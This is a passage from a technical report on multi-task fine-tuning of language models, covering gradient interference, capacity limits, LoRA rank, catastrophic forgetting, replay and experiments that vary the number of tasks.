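For unrelated tasks, zero is a sensible first guess for ρ. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) shows by simulation that the cosine of two random vectors drops quickly towards zero as their dimension grows, and a language model's gradient has millions or billions of dimensions. But updates in real fine-tuning can be far from random. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* compares the total weight changes from separate LoRA runs on mathematics, science, logic and code. With supervised fine-tuning,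 the cosines had absolute values between about 0.1 and 1, and the changes for mathematics and code pointed in opposite directions. With reinforcement learning, the cosines were around 0.00001. These cosines compare whole updates from single-task runs, so they only suggest what ρ might be during joint training.

### Dilution is not conflict

At ρ = 0, tasks do not oppose each other on average, but at K = 16 dilution still slows each task to a sixteenth of its single-task speed per step. Under a fixed total budget, each task makes about as much progress as it would if trained alone on its share of the examples.

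The formula separates the two effects when written as (1/K) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ). The factor 1/K is dilution. A fixed per-task budget cancels it, because the number of steps grows with K. The remaining factor measures how much the tasks help or hinder each other. At K = 16 it is 2.5 for ρ = 0.1, exactly 1 for ρ = 0 and 0.25 for ρ = −0.05. In the last case, three-quarters of the expected progress is lost, and recovering it would take more steps at the same ratio.

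This analysis covers only small steps from one point, and gradients change as training goes on. The dilution is also weaker if the optimiser keeps its steps at a constant length. The average alignment is then the square root of the figure above, or 0.25 instead of 0.0625 for 16 unrelated tasks. The averaging formula can therefore explain slow progress on each task, but it can't show what a fully trained model will be unable to do.

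### Which features a narrow model keeps

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies that limit in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The data is a mixture of K regression tasks. In each task, the model predicts several numbers computed from a random input, and each number depends on one direction in the input, called a feature. A feature's strength is the amount of the task's loss it accounts for. No two tasks share a feature.

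The network passes every input through one shared layer, then through a separate linear output layer for each task. The width of the shared layer, w, limits how many features it can keep. (Huang and colleagues write N for width, but in this report N is the number of parameters.) An output layer can reproduce every feature that the shared layer keeps but none that it drops, so the total loss is the sum, over the dropped features, of the task's frequency times the feature's strength. Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility. The loss is lowest when the network keeps the w features with the largest utilities.

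Suppose one task makes up 85% of the data and another 15%, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. If a feature's utility is its strength times its task's share of the data, the common task's utilities are 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09, and the rare task's are 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02. A network of width 2 keeps two features of the common task and none of the rare one. It could have kept the main feature of each, but keeping the common task's second feature lowers the total loss more than keeping the rare task's first.

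Huang and colleagues tested the rule by training networks of many widths on 32 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law, and the measured loss on each task closely matched the rule's prediction. For six widths from 8 to 256, they extended training from 100,000 steps to a million. The tasks that hadn't fit after 100,000 steps still didn't fit after a million, and their loss stayed near that of always predicting the average. When the tasks also differed in complexity, utility predicted the order of learning, but frequency alone no longer did.

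### Why common tasks stop getting in the way

Between examples of a rare task, updates from the common tasks can also overwrite what the network has learned about it. Huang and colleagues proved that the combined gradient of the common tasks has a length of at most 2√(μδ), where μ is their largest utility and δ is the part of their loss that the shared layer hasn't yet explained, so the gradient approaches zero as δ does. Once a wide network has learned the common tasks, they barely change its weights, and the remaining width is free for rare ones.

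In a narrow network, δ stays large and the common tasks keep changing the shared weights. A rare feature lasts only if its utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature in the shared layer. Otherwise the network learns it from a rare batch and then loses it. In the smallest example, with one neuron and two unrelated tasks, G common steps between rare batches multiply a weak alignment with the rare task by about e^(−2ηG), where η is the step size. With η = 0.01 and G = 100, about 14% of the alignment is left.

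To test this, the researchers withheld the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps and then put the missing examples into one batch, so the task's overall frequency didn't change. Longer gaps lowered the final rare-task signal at every width, but far more steeply in narrow networks. Including a task in the joint mixture therefore protects it from being forgotten only if its examples appear often enough for the model's size.

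They then looked for the same pattern in language models. They pretrained OLMo models (an open family from the Allen Institute for AI) with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of text, mixing in invented tasks such as comparing the hidden values of two arbitrary words. When the comparison task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch of about 4.2 million tokens, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve of task loss against general language loss. But at about one example per batch, the smaller models' task loss levelled off early, while the larger models kept improving.

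The gradient measurements support this account less clearly. On the neurons most involved in the comparison task, Huang and colleagues measured the cosine between the task's gradient and the gradient from the rest of the batch. It was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter one. The larger value is positive on average, so it isn't gradient conflict, although they describe it as interference from random collisions. Its large spread shows that ordinary text affected these neurons much more in the small model.

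These experiments varied width and frequency, but the number of tasks hardly changed. They also trained models from scratch, whereas fine-tuning starts with features the model has already learned. The exact rule has been proved only for the linear case.

### What the rule implies for K

Huang and colleagues don't work out how loss grows with K, but it follows from their rule in a simple case. Suppose K equally frequent tasks share no features, and the jth feature of each task has strength 1/j². The utilities are then the same for every task, so the model keeps the strongest w/K features of each. The remaining loss is the sum of 1/j² over the features it doesn't keep, which is roughly K/w when it keeps many features per task.

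A task's total strength is π²/6, or about 1.645. Dividing the leftover loss by this total gives the unexplained share. For w = 64:

| K | Features kept per task | Unexplained share of each task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 16 | 3.7% |
| 16 | 4 | 13.5% |
| 64 | 1 | 39.2% |

The row for K = 1 is the single-task baseline, so interference is about 2.7 percentage points with 4 tasks and 12.5 with 16. The calculation assumes unlimited training, so none of this interference is dilution. Width has to grow in proportion to K to keep the loss constant.

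The growth rate depends on the strengths we assumed. If they fall as 1/j^a, with a above 1, the leftover loss grows roughly as (K/w)^(a−1). Quadrupling K then doubles the loss for a = 1.5 and multiplies it by 16 for a = 3. Because the exponent depends on a, the exponents that researchers have fitted for languages in pretraining may not carry over to fine-tuning tasks.

Interference can even be zero until the number of tasks passes a threshold. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) had already modeled skills that are each a single feature. In their model, a network with room for w skills holds the w most frequent, and its loss comes from the rest. If all K skills are equally frequent, there is no loss until K exceeds w, and beyond that the network lacks whole skills. Huang and colleagues saw nearly this pattern with 32 single-feature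 tasks, where a network of width w learned the w most frequent tasks. The gradual rise in the table comes from giving each task a long tail of weaker features.

When tasks appear at unequal frequencies, a new task doesn't always take capacity from the others. If it is so rare that even its best feature has lower utility than every feature the network already keeps, the existing tasks lose no features and the new task fails. A frequent new task displaces the lowest-utility existing features, whichever tasks they belong to. Gradient projection can change the direction of a training step, but it can't make the network wider.

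### Shared features loosen the limit

A feature that several tasks use takes up one place in the shared layer, and its utility is the sum of its utilities for those tasks. In the example with 16 tasks and w = 64, suppose all tasks have the same four strongest features. These take 4 places instead of 64, which leaves 60 for private features. The average unexplained share falls from 13.5% to about 7.4%. If the tasks shared every feature, the unexplained share would be 0.9% for any K.

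Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, uses information theory to prove a more general version. If a shared representation can carry at most C bits about the input, and the labels of the K tasks overlap by R bits, then it carries at most (C + R)/K bits about each task's label on average. For unrelated tasks, R is zero and the limit falls as 1/K. For such tasks with C = 8, the limit is 2 bits per task at K = 4 and half a bit at K = 16. If R grows in proportion to K, the average needn't fall towards zero. The formula gives only an upper limit. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so with C = 8 the limit has no effect on eight or fewer such tasks.

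The linear tasks discussed earlier stop competing once the shared layer has a width of at least K, but Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, point out that there may then be no positive transfer either, so a task with few examples may not benefit from the others. They therefore recommend limiting the width of the shared layer. In the experiments in *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021), by contrast, larger networks had less interference and more positive transfer, with diminishing returns. Both results can be right, because the linear theory shows only that solutions without transfer exist.

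### What a LoRA rank limits

A rank-16 LoRA adapter can have room for more than 16 features, so its rank r is not equivalent to the width w. The rank limits the correction to each matrix, but an adapter usually changes many matrices, and the frozen model already contains most of the features that fine-tuning needs. One direction can also serve several tasks, since the prompt affects what later layers do with it.

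*LoRASpace* (2026) measures how quickly separately trained adapters use up the available directions. In a collection of 48 rank-8 adapters for a model 4,096 units wide, the adapters used nearly separate directions throughout. In another collection, with 196 rank-16 adapters and a narrower model, each new adapter added about 11 new directions until the sum of their ranks reached the layer's width, and about one after that. All 196 together filled only 79% of the width. These results concern merging, and joint training can use directions more efficiently. Overlapping directions also don't by themselves prove a loss of performance.

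*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares an adapter's capacity with the amount of information in the training data instead of the number of tasks. It tested adapters with ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. On larger ones, low-rank adapters learned at the normal rate at first, then more slowly, but their loss didn't hit a fixed floor. A low rank can therefore look like a permanent limit if training stops too early.

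Numbers from the same article allow a very rough estimate. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and text carries about 1 bit per token at typical losses. A rank-16 adapter, with 16 times as many parameters, could then memorise around 96 million tokens. If each task adds 5 million tokens, the training data reaches that limit at about 19 tasks. If the total number of tokens is fixed instead, adding tasks needn't bring this particular limit any closer. Useful learning also usually requires much less than memorising everything.

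If rank were the main bottleneck in joint training, raising it should close the gap to separate adapters. The Ortho-LoRA experiments found part of that effect. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) also found that success on four jointly trained robot tasks rose with rank, although the tasks differed a lot in how much rank they needed. Khan's own results suggest otherwise. On eight language-understanding tasks, raising a shared adapter's rank from 2 to 64 increased its average score only from 0.712 to 0.715, while eight private adapters with a total rank of 64 reached 0.730. On 12 emotion labels, the shared adapter's score fell from 0.744 at rank 4 to 0.682 at rank 32, with a wide margin of error at the higher rank. Khan's theory predicts that a shared adapter's score will level off, but a shortage of capacity can't explain why adding capacity would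 lower it. Unstable training seems a more likely cause.

*Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization* (2025) tests the same question on an image model. A single shared adapter stayed below the single-task baseline at every rank. With a separate adapter for each task, the average result rose from 2.05% below the baseline at rank 4 to 1.13% above it at rank 64. This suggests that at least some of the interference came from sharing parameters rather than from having too few of them.

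## When does training on more tasks reduce forgetting?

Adding tasks to a joint mixture uses up capacity, but it should also reduce forgetting, for three reasons that are easy to confuse.

Rehearsal is the obvious reason that training on more tasks could reduce forgetting, since other tasks can't simply overwrite a task that stays in the mixture. Relearning may also help, since a network that has learned a task, partly lost it and learned it again may lose it more slowly the next time and recover it faster. The most speculative reason is that a mixture of many different tasks might keep a model closer to its pretrained abilities than one narrow task would.

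Of variety, rehearsal and relearning, only variety depends on the number of tasks, K. The other two require the model to see old data again, regardless of K. The three are hard to separate in practice because experiments that add tasks usually also add repetitions and training steps.

### Ten tasks that keep coming back

Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, trained a small image network, starting from random weights, on ten tasks, adding one per episode. Each task was a yes-or-no question about a picture of four or five shapes, such as whether it contained a red object. Half of the training examples in an episode came from the new task, and the other half came equally from the earlier tasks. An episode ended only when the network reached 95% accuracy on every task so far.

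The network therefore kept training on the old tasks, but with fewer examples of each as the sequence grew. One pass through the data had 45,000 examples, of which 22,500 came from task 1 in episode 2 but only 2,500 in episode 10. Accuracy on task 1 still dropped at the start of each episode, but by less each time, and in the last few episodes it hardly dropped at all. The amount of retraining an old task needed fell roughly as a power law in the number of times the network had already trained on it.

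To measure forgetting without rehearsal, Davidson and Mozer copied the network at the start of each episode and trained the copy on the new task alone. They wrote accuracy on an old task as 0.5 + 0.5m, where m is the strength of the memory and 0.5 is the score from guessing. They then fitted m = αe^(−βt), where t counts batches of training on the new task. If α is 0.9, accuracy starts at 95% and falls to about 67% after 1/β batches. (A power law fitted the later part of the curves only somewhat worse, so the exact shape of the decay is uncertain.)

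The decay rate β fell with each extra round of practice on a task, which supports the relearning explanation. It was also lower for tasks later in the sequence. From the third task on, this was true even among tasks that the network had practised only once, which practice on the task itself can't explain.

This is the closest these experiments come to showing an effect of K. But the network had also seen far more images by the later episodes, and all the tasks were closely related. Davidson and Mozer attribute most of the benefit to learning how to process images in general. A pretrained language model already has most of the equivalent skill for text, so the effect may be much smaller in fine-tuning.

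### A thousand tasks made from a few classes

Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions About Catastrophic Forgetting*, built sequences of up to 1,000 tasks. For each task, they picked a few classes at random from an image dataset, trained the network on only those classes, then tested it on every class in the dataset. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so with two classes per task, each class comes back about once every five tasks.

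During the first few tasks, the network seemed to forget everything except the current classes. Over hundreds of tasks, its overall accuracy rose, and on handwritten digits most versions eventually matched the accuracy of ordinary shuffled training. The most reliable version used gradient descent without momentum and blocked updates to the outputs for classes absent from the current task.

This result doesn't show what happens at K = 1,000, because the largest dataset had 200 classes. In a sequence of 1,000 tasks, most of the tasks reused classes the model had already seen, in new combinations.

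When Lesort and colleagues increased the number of distinct classes but kept the sequence at 1,000 tasks, accuracy fell further behind shuffled training on the same classes. Adding classes makes each one return less often. With two classes per task, a class returns every 10 tasks if there are 20 classes and every 50 if there are 100.

They also gave the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 very different frequencies. The table shows average accuracy over the last 100 of 1,000 tasks.

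| How often a class appears | Narrowest network | Network 16 times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 task in 10 | 41.4% | 45.9% |
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 15.4% | 32.0% |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Extra width helped most with classes that returned only occasionally, much as Huang and colleagues found for rare tasks in joint training. Neither network retained the rarest classes at all.

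A separate test isolated relearning by repeating one five-class task every five tasks. In between, the network trained on other classes with scrambled pixels. Accuracy on the repeated task collapsed between visits, but accuracy after one more pass through its data rose gradually over repeated visits. That helps someone who can retrain the model before using it, but not the support desk, whose model has to label intents immediately.

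### Replaying old instruction data

The language-model version of this experiment began with a large K, using T0, a family of models trained jointly on 50 datasets, all phrased as instructions. In *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022) taught T0 eight more tasks in sequence, including simplifying text and writing haiku. With each new task, they mixed in a fraction r of every earlier dataset.

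They first varied the replay rate r on three of the new tasks, one at a time. With no replay, T0 lost its ability on 12 datasets that it had never trained on. Replaying 0.25% kept that ability almost stable, and replaying 1% kept it stable. After training on all eight tasks with 1% replay, the 11-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 54.2 to 53.7 on its original training tasks and from 65.6 to 64.4 on the 12 untrained datasets. The 3-billion-parameter model lost a little under 2 points on each. Reversing the order of the eight tasks made little difference.

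The 1% is a share of each old dataset, not of the training mixture, so replayed examples can make up much more than 1% of training. Scialom and colleagues counted each dataset as 100,000 examples, so 50 old datasets supply 50,000 replayed examples. If the new task also has 100,000 examples and training samples evenly from the combined set, a third of the training goes to old tasks. Replaying 0.25% of each old dataset would lower that share to 11%.

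Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Forget About It*, compared replay with joint training. They fine-tuned models on mathematics and then on law, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The replay runs used 10% old data.

| Model | Maths only | Then law, no replay | Then law, with replay | Maths and law jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 38% | 0% | 33% | 40% |
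| Llama 2 7B | 42% | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60% | 0% | 51% | 59% |

Replay reduced the gap between joint and sequential training (J − Q) from 40–59 points to 5–8. Halving Qwen2.5's replay to 5% lowered its score to 41%. Differences of a few points are not very reliable. For example, Llama 2 seems to gain from replay compared with training on maths alone, but Kleiman and colleagues elsewhere give its maths-only score as 55%.

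A model can generate the old examples itself, so they don't have to be stored. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a model with 2 million parameters to add, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, in that order. Plain sequential training destroyed each earlier skill. When they also trained on examples of the old tasks sampled from a frozen copy of the model, the model forgot nothing.

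They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a hardware description language. Penalising changes to the model's predictions almost eliminated forgetting, whether they applied the penalty to text the model had generated or to another model's pretraining data. Ordinary training on the other model's pretraining data caused more forgetting than no replay at all, possibly because the model had to learn an unfamiliar distribution. So replay data should resemble what the model already knows, or training should penalise changes to the model's predictions on that data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that approximate regularised replay reduced forgetting in LoRA fine-tuning more than sevenfold without slowing learning of the new task.

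A saved copy of a model's old weights can sometimes replace old training data. Kleiman and colleagues repeatedly averaged the model's weights with those saved before the new task. On a sequence of four text-classification tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 79.9% with averaging and 78.6% with replay of old data, although replay methods could do better on smaller models.

### Does variety protect pretrained abilities?

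The variety in T0's joint training on 50 datasets made little difference to how much it forgot. Scialom and colleagues tested this by teaching the same eight tasks to T5, the pretrained model from which T0 was made. On questions about COVID-19, the T0 model with 3 billion parameters finished at 86.8, against 90.0 when tuned on that task alone. The T5 model of the same size finished at 85.8, against 89.9, and a much smaller T5 finished at 49.5, against 54.1.

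Scialom and colleagues concluded that the resistance to forgetting comes from pretraining, since a randomly initialized network did badly. But that network scored so poorly even when tuned on a single task that it had little performance to lose. All the runs also used 1% replay, so they don't show whether initial training on varied tasks would help a model trained without replay.

A comparison in Kalajdzievski's study suggests that training on varied data preserves only the abilities that the data exercises. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on either OpenOrca, a broad collection of instructions and answers, or 100 news articles. The model retained more of its reasoning ability after training on OpenOrca, which contains a lot of reasoning. But of 50 harmful requests, the original model refused 32, the news model 24 and the OpenOrca model only 16. OpenOrca presumably reduced refusals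 more because it taught the model to follow instructions. Fifty requests is a small sample, but the gap is large.

Varied data can also help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) mixed general web text into the fine-tuning data of models with 150 million parameters. Without it, a model would have needed up to 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same loss, but only 1.09 times as much for code. The gain disappeared when 75% of the target data had already appeared in pretraining. With Llama 3.1 8B, replaying instruction data raised web-navigation accuracy by up to 4.5%.

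This makes a varied mixture more attractive, but it is only indirect evidence about forgetting, because Kotha and Liang measured how well the model learned the target domain and varied the share of general text, not the number of tasks. Neither they nor Scialom and colleagues tested whether 50 tasks protect pretrained abilities better than 5 given the same total amount of training.

### When more tasks bring more forgetting

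The T0 models forget badly when they are trained on new tasks without data from earlier ones. Kleiman and colleagues trained the versions with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on six generation tasks in sequence, starting with text simplification. Both models' loss on simplification kept rising as they learned the later tasks. After 2,000 steps, the smaller model's loss was of the same order of magnitude as that of a model trained on every task except simplification.

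Kleiman and colleagues describe this as a return to the level of a model that never learned the task, which is a bit strong because the two levels match only in order of magnitude. Each new task also added training steps, so the experiment can't show whether the harm came from the number of tasks or just from longer training.

*FOREVER* (2026) measured the loss on earlier tasks while Qwen3-0.6B learned ten more. The loss rose by 0.0023 per step in the first 60 steps, or about 0.14 in total, and more slowly after that. If forgetting speeds up again each time the task changes, ten short tasks could cause more forgetting than one long task with the same total number of steps.

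But losses don't always accumulate. *GeRe* (2025) trained a model on 15 tasks in sequence. Scores on two of them, which test whether one sentence follows from another, fell and later recovered as the model learned other tasks. The paper suggests that the model still had the underlying skill but was no longer interpreting the instructions correctly.

Forgetting can also come mostly from a few bad combinations of tasks. In *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks in sequence, with replay throughout. In one set of tasks, two of the ten accounted for more than half of all forgetting. Among 80 pairings of an old task with a newly learned one, the worst five lowered success on the old task by 20% on average, while the other 75 raised it by 0.1%.

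In one bad pairing, the robot learned to put cream cheese in a bowl, then learned to put the bowl on a plate. After the second task, it started to grab the bowl when it should have picked up the cheese. The two tasks had similar scenes and instructions but required different actions.

More tasks mean more chances of a harmful pairing. Suppose that one pairing in 16 is harmful, as here, and that pairings are independent. A task followed by three others then has an 18% chance of at least one harmful pairing, and a task followed by nine has a 44% chance. Pairings of real tasks are surely not independent, but the calculation shows how forgetting can grow with K even when most new tasks do no harm.

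Forgetting depended heavily on which old examples were replayed. Du and colleagues identified old examples that looked like the new task but needed different actions. When they removed the top 10% of these examples from the old data, forgetting rose more than 4.5-fold, although the replay buffer stayed the same size. Adding more of them to a small buffer reduced forgetting in the worst pairings by 63%.

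### Scaling laws for forgetting

Kalajdzievski fitted a law for fine-tuning without replay. Each run trained a LoRA adapter with a rank between 8 and 256 on one of the two datasets for 260 steps. Forgetting, F, is the mismatch between the tuned model's predictions and the original model's on Wikipedia text. With M for the number of tuned parameters and U for the number of update steps, the law is

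F = s − c[(a/M)^α + (b/U)^β]^ρ.

The other letters are fitted constants. As M or U grows, the bracket shrinks and F rises towards the ceiling s, which is why Kalajdzievski calls the formula a shifted power law. On OpenOrca, α is 0.035, β is 0.147 and ρ is 7.7. Because ρ multiplies the small exponents α and β, the distance from the ceiling would shrink as U^(−1.1) if the term in M were negligible. The law explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on OpenOrca and 98% on the news articles.

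Forgetting also rose almost linearly as the fine-tuning loss fell. Each 0.1 drop in loss came with about 0.17 more forgetting on OpenOrca and 0.11 more on the news articles. Stopping early or tuning fewer parameters therefore reduced forgetting mainly because the model learned less.

K doesn't appear in this law, and every run used a single dataset. Adding tasks could affect the prediction only by changing the number of steps.

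A later law includes replay. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens and replacing up to 5% of the mixture with pretraining text. Their formula for the pretraining loss L after fine-tuning is

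L = L₀ + A·D^β/((1 + Bp)N)^α + E.

Here L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N the model size and p the share of pretraining text in the mixture. The researchers fitted A, B, E, α and β separately for each kind of text. In this formula, replay has the same effect as multiplying the model size by 1 + Bp. For research papers B is 544, so 1% replay is equivalent to using a model 6.4 times the size.

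The middle term contains all the effects of data, model size and replay. The table shows how much it shrinks with 1% replay and how much it grows with 16 times as much fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning text | α | β | B | Reduction with 1% replay | Increase with 16 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.53 | 0.10 | 287 | 2.0 times | 1.3 times |
| Research papers | 0.74 | 0.30 | 544 | 4.0 times | 2.3 times |
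| Mathematics | 0.74 | 0.44 | 9,135 | 28 times | 3.4 times |

Bethune and colleagues' rule of thumb that 1% replay prevents forgetting is somewhat too strong. For the smallest model and 30 million tokens of research papers, their constants give a value of about 0.62 for the middle term of their formula without replay and 0.16 with 1% replay. The constant E adds 0.06 in both cases, which they attribute to restarting training at a higher learning rate.

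The formula's average error was 0.49% of the total loss, or about 0.015 if the loss is around 3. That is small compared with the middle term of 0.62, but less so for the largest model, where that term is only about 0.05.

This law doesn't include K either. If 16 tasks behaved like one larger dataset, the last column of the table would apply to a move from one task to 16 with a fixed budget per task. Bethune and colleagues trained on one kind of text at a time, so they didn't test that assumption.

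A 1% replay share may also be far too little for longer training on very different data. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model with 99 million parameters on a general web dataset, then French, then German. Its final loss on the web data was 4.70 without replay, 4.03 with 25% replay and 3.60 with 50%. A model with 560 million parameters and no replay reached 4.20, so even 25% replay reduced the loss more than making the model over five times larger. The paper's power-law fits relate loss to model size and, again, do not include K.

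### The conditions for protection

The second half of the conjecture holds for the K tasks in a mixture if each task appears often enough, but this requires a larger share of training as K grows. If each old dataset is as large as the new one and training replays a fraction r of each, replay takes up rK/(1 + rK) of the training. At r = 1%, that is 9% for 10 old tasks, half for 100 and two-thirds for 200. Holding replay at 10% of the mixture instead leaves each of 100 old tasks with 0.1%. Replaying some old tasks can partly protect others from forgetting, as T0's untrained datasets show, but Lesort's rarest classes got almost no such protection.

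The model also needs spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained two models of 6 million parameters, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one could learn Spanish only by getting somewhat worse at English. A stronger penalty just made it learn less Spanish, and more replay can't solve that problem either.

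How well replay protects abilities outside the mixture depends on what the replayed data covers. *Replay on Demand* (2026) adds old data when the model's loss on it rises above the pretrained level, but this can't detect whether an ability has been forgotten if the old data doesn't test it.

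## What happened in experiments that varied the number of tasks?

Several groups have trained the same kind of model on different numbers of tasks and got conflicting results, partly because they didn't all measure the same thing. The early studies used instruction tuning, which phrases many tasks as written instructions so that the model learns to follow new ones. They mostly tested the model on tasks it had never trained on. Interference is a drop in performance on a task the model was trained on, so scores on unseen tasks can rise while interference grows.

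Scores on trained tasks are more useful here, even without a single-task baseline. The specialist's score S doesn't depend on the number of tasks K, so if the joint score J falls by 3 points as K grows, interference (S − J) has risen by 3 points.

### More instruction tasks, better scores on unseen ones

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, introduced FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model tuned on instructions. They set aside three groups of tasks, including commonsense reasoning, for testing and trained on between one and seven other groups, adding those with the most tasks first. The average score on the test groups rose with each added training group except sentiment analysis, and showed no sign of levelling off at seven.

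Wei and colleagues also tuned models of five sizes on the full mixture of about 40 tasks. Tuning made the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters better at unseen tasks, but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. The researchers suggest that 40 tasks may fill a small model's capacity. But the number of tasks didn't vary in this comparison, and much smaller models improved on unseen tasks after training on hundreds of tasks in later experiments, so capacity is probably not the whole explanation.

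The collections then grew quickly. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) assembled more than 1,600 tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. Chung and colleagues (2022) tuned the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM on the 1,836 tasks of the Flan 2022 collection. Both found that training on more tasks improved performance on unseen tasks. The task counts are rough because each collection defines a task differently.

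In *ExT5*, Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021) mixed random sets of 30, 55 and 80 tasks into the pretraining of a T5 model, then fine-tuned it on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. With batches of 512 examples, more tasks generally led to a higher final score. With batches of 128 the trend was weaker, possibly because gradients from many tasks are noisy and a large batch averages out more of the noise.

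The SuperGLUE score was 76.1 without any added tasks, 77.0 with 55 random tasks and 79.9 with the whole collection of 107. The collection includes SuperGLUE's own tasks, and larger random sets are more likely to contain them. Any given SuperGLUE task has a 28% chance of being in a random set of 30 and a 75% chance of being in a set of 80. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra training on the test tasks.

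### Trained and unseen tasks in the same models

Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, measured both kinds of score. They fine-tuned five sizes of T5, up to 11 billion parameters, on random sets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,873 tasks. Every set included the same eight test tasks, four on answering questions and four on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

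Scores on these eight trained tasks rose until the mixture had about 200 tasks, then fell. Larger models peaked at a higher number of tasks, and their scores fell less afterward. Scores on MMLU, a 57-subject exam that was not in any of the mixtures, rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks. Only the smallest model got its best MMLU score with fewer tasks than the full collection.

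Interference on the trained tasks shrank up to about 200 tasks and grew after that. This fairly directly supports the first half of the conjecture, but only at numbers of tasks far beyond what most organisations need. If a support desk had ten tasks that behaved like these, adding more would still reduce interference.

Dilution could explain the later fall without any conflict between tasks. If every task gets an equal share of training, the eight test tasks make up 4% of a 200-task mixture but only 0.4% of the full one.

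The number of tasks alone also looks like a weak explanation for interference. About 1,556 of the collection's tasks come from *Super-NaturalInstructions*. When Longpre and colleagues left them all out of an equally weighted mixture, the score on trained tasks rose only from 64.9 to 65.9. Leaving out the program-synthesis tasks instead raised it to 66.9.

In another test, they made extra tasks by swapping inputs and outputs, so that the model sees an answer and has to write the question. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained without these tasks, its MMLU score dropped from 50.3 to 41.7, but its score on trained tasks stayed at 73.8. The apparent benefit of the extra tasks therefore depends on which score is used.

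Longpre and colleagues also compared the model tuned on the whole collection with T5 specialists, each tuned on a single task. In some cases, usually where a task had little data, the model tuned on the whole collection beat the specialist, which shows positive transfer with thousands of tasks. Specialists that started from this model did better than those that started from plain T5, so a large mixture can also be useful as a first stage before training on a single task.

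Performance can peak much earlier. *SMART* (2024) describes a method that picks a few representative tasks first. Its performance peaked after those few and declined as more tasks were added. The paper argues that how performance changes with the number of tasks depends on the order in which they are added. In its design, adding tasks also leaves fewer examples for each one.

### The same models, with two budgets

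In another experiment by Aribandi and colleagues, many of the results changed sign depending on the budget. They sorted 24 datasets into eight families of three, such as summarisation, dialogue and closed-book question answering, where the model answers from memory. They then fine-tuned a T5 model with 220 million parameters on each family alone (three datasets) and on every pair of families (six datasets).

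The researchers trained each two-family model for 200,000 steps, split evenly between the two families. They tested each single-family model after 100,000 steps, when it had received as much of its family's data as a two-family model did, and again after 200,000 steps, when it had received as much total training.

With eight families, there are 56 effects of one family on another. Measured against the 100,000-step models, 21 of them were harmful. Measured against the 200,000-step models, 38 were. The scores for closed-book question answering show how this happens:

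| Training | Score on closed-book questions |
|---|---|
| Alone, 100,000 steps | 14.68 |
| Alone, 200,000 steps | 19.98 |
| With commonsense reasoning, 200,000 steps | 16.48 |
| With summarisation, 200,000 steps | 7.84 |

Adding commonsense reasoning raised the score by 1.8 points or lowered it by 3.5, depending on the baseline. A user with a fixed computing budget does lose the 3.5 points, but much of that loss is dilution. Adding summarisation, however, lowered the score well below both baselines, so dilution can't explain all of that drop.

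### A best number that grows with the data

Jung and Jung (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning*, varied the number of tasks and the amount of data together. Their five tasks were programming, mathematics, history questions, grammar correction and creative writing. They trained models on all 31 possible subsets of these tasks at four data budgets. Because they also varied the proportions, they tried 51 mixtures in all. They tested each model on all five tasks.

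Training on one or two tasks worked best with small datasets, while well-matched mixtures of three did best with larger ones. Programming and mathematics helped each other, but programming and creative writing interfered with each other.

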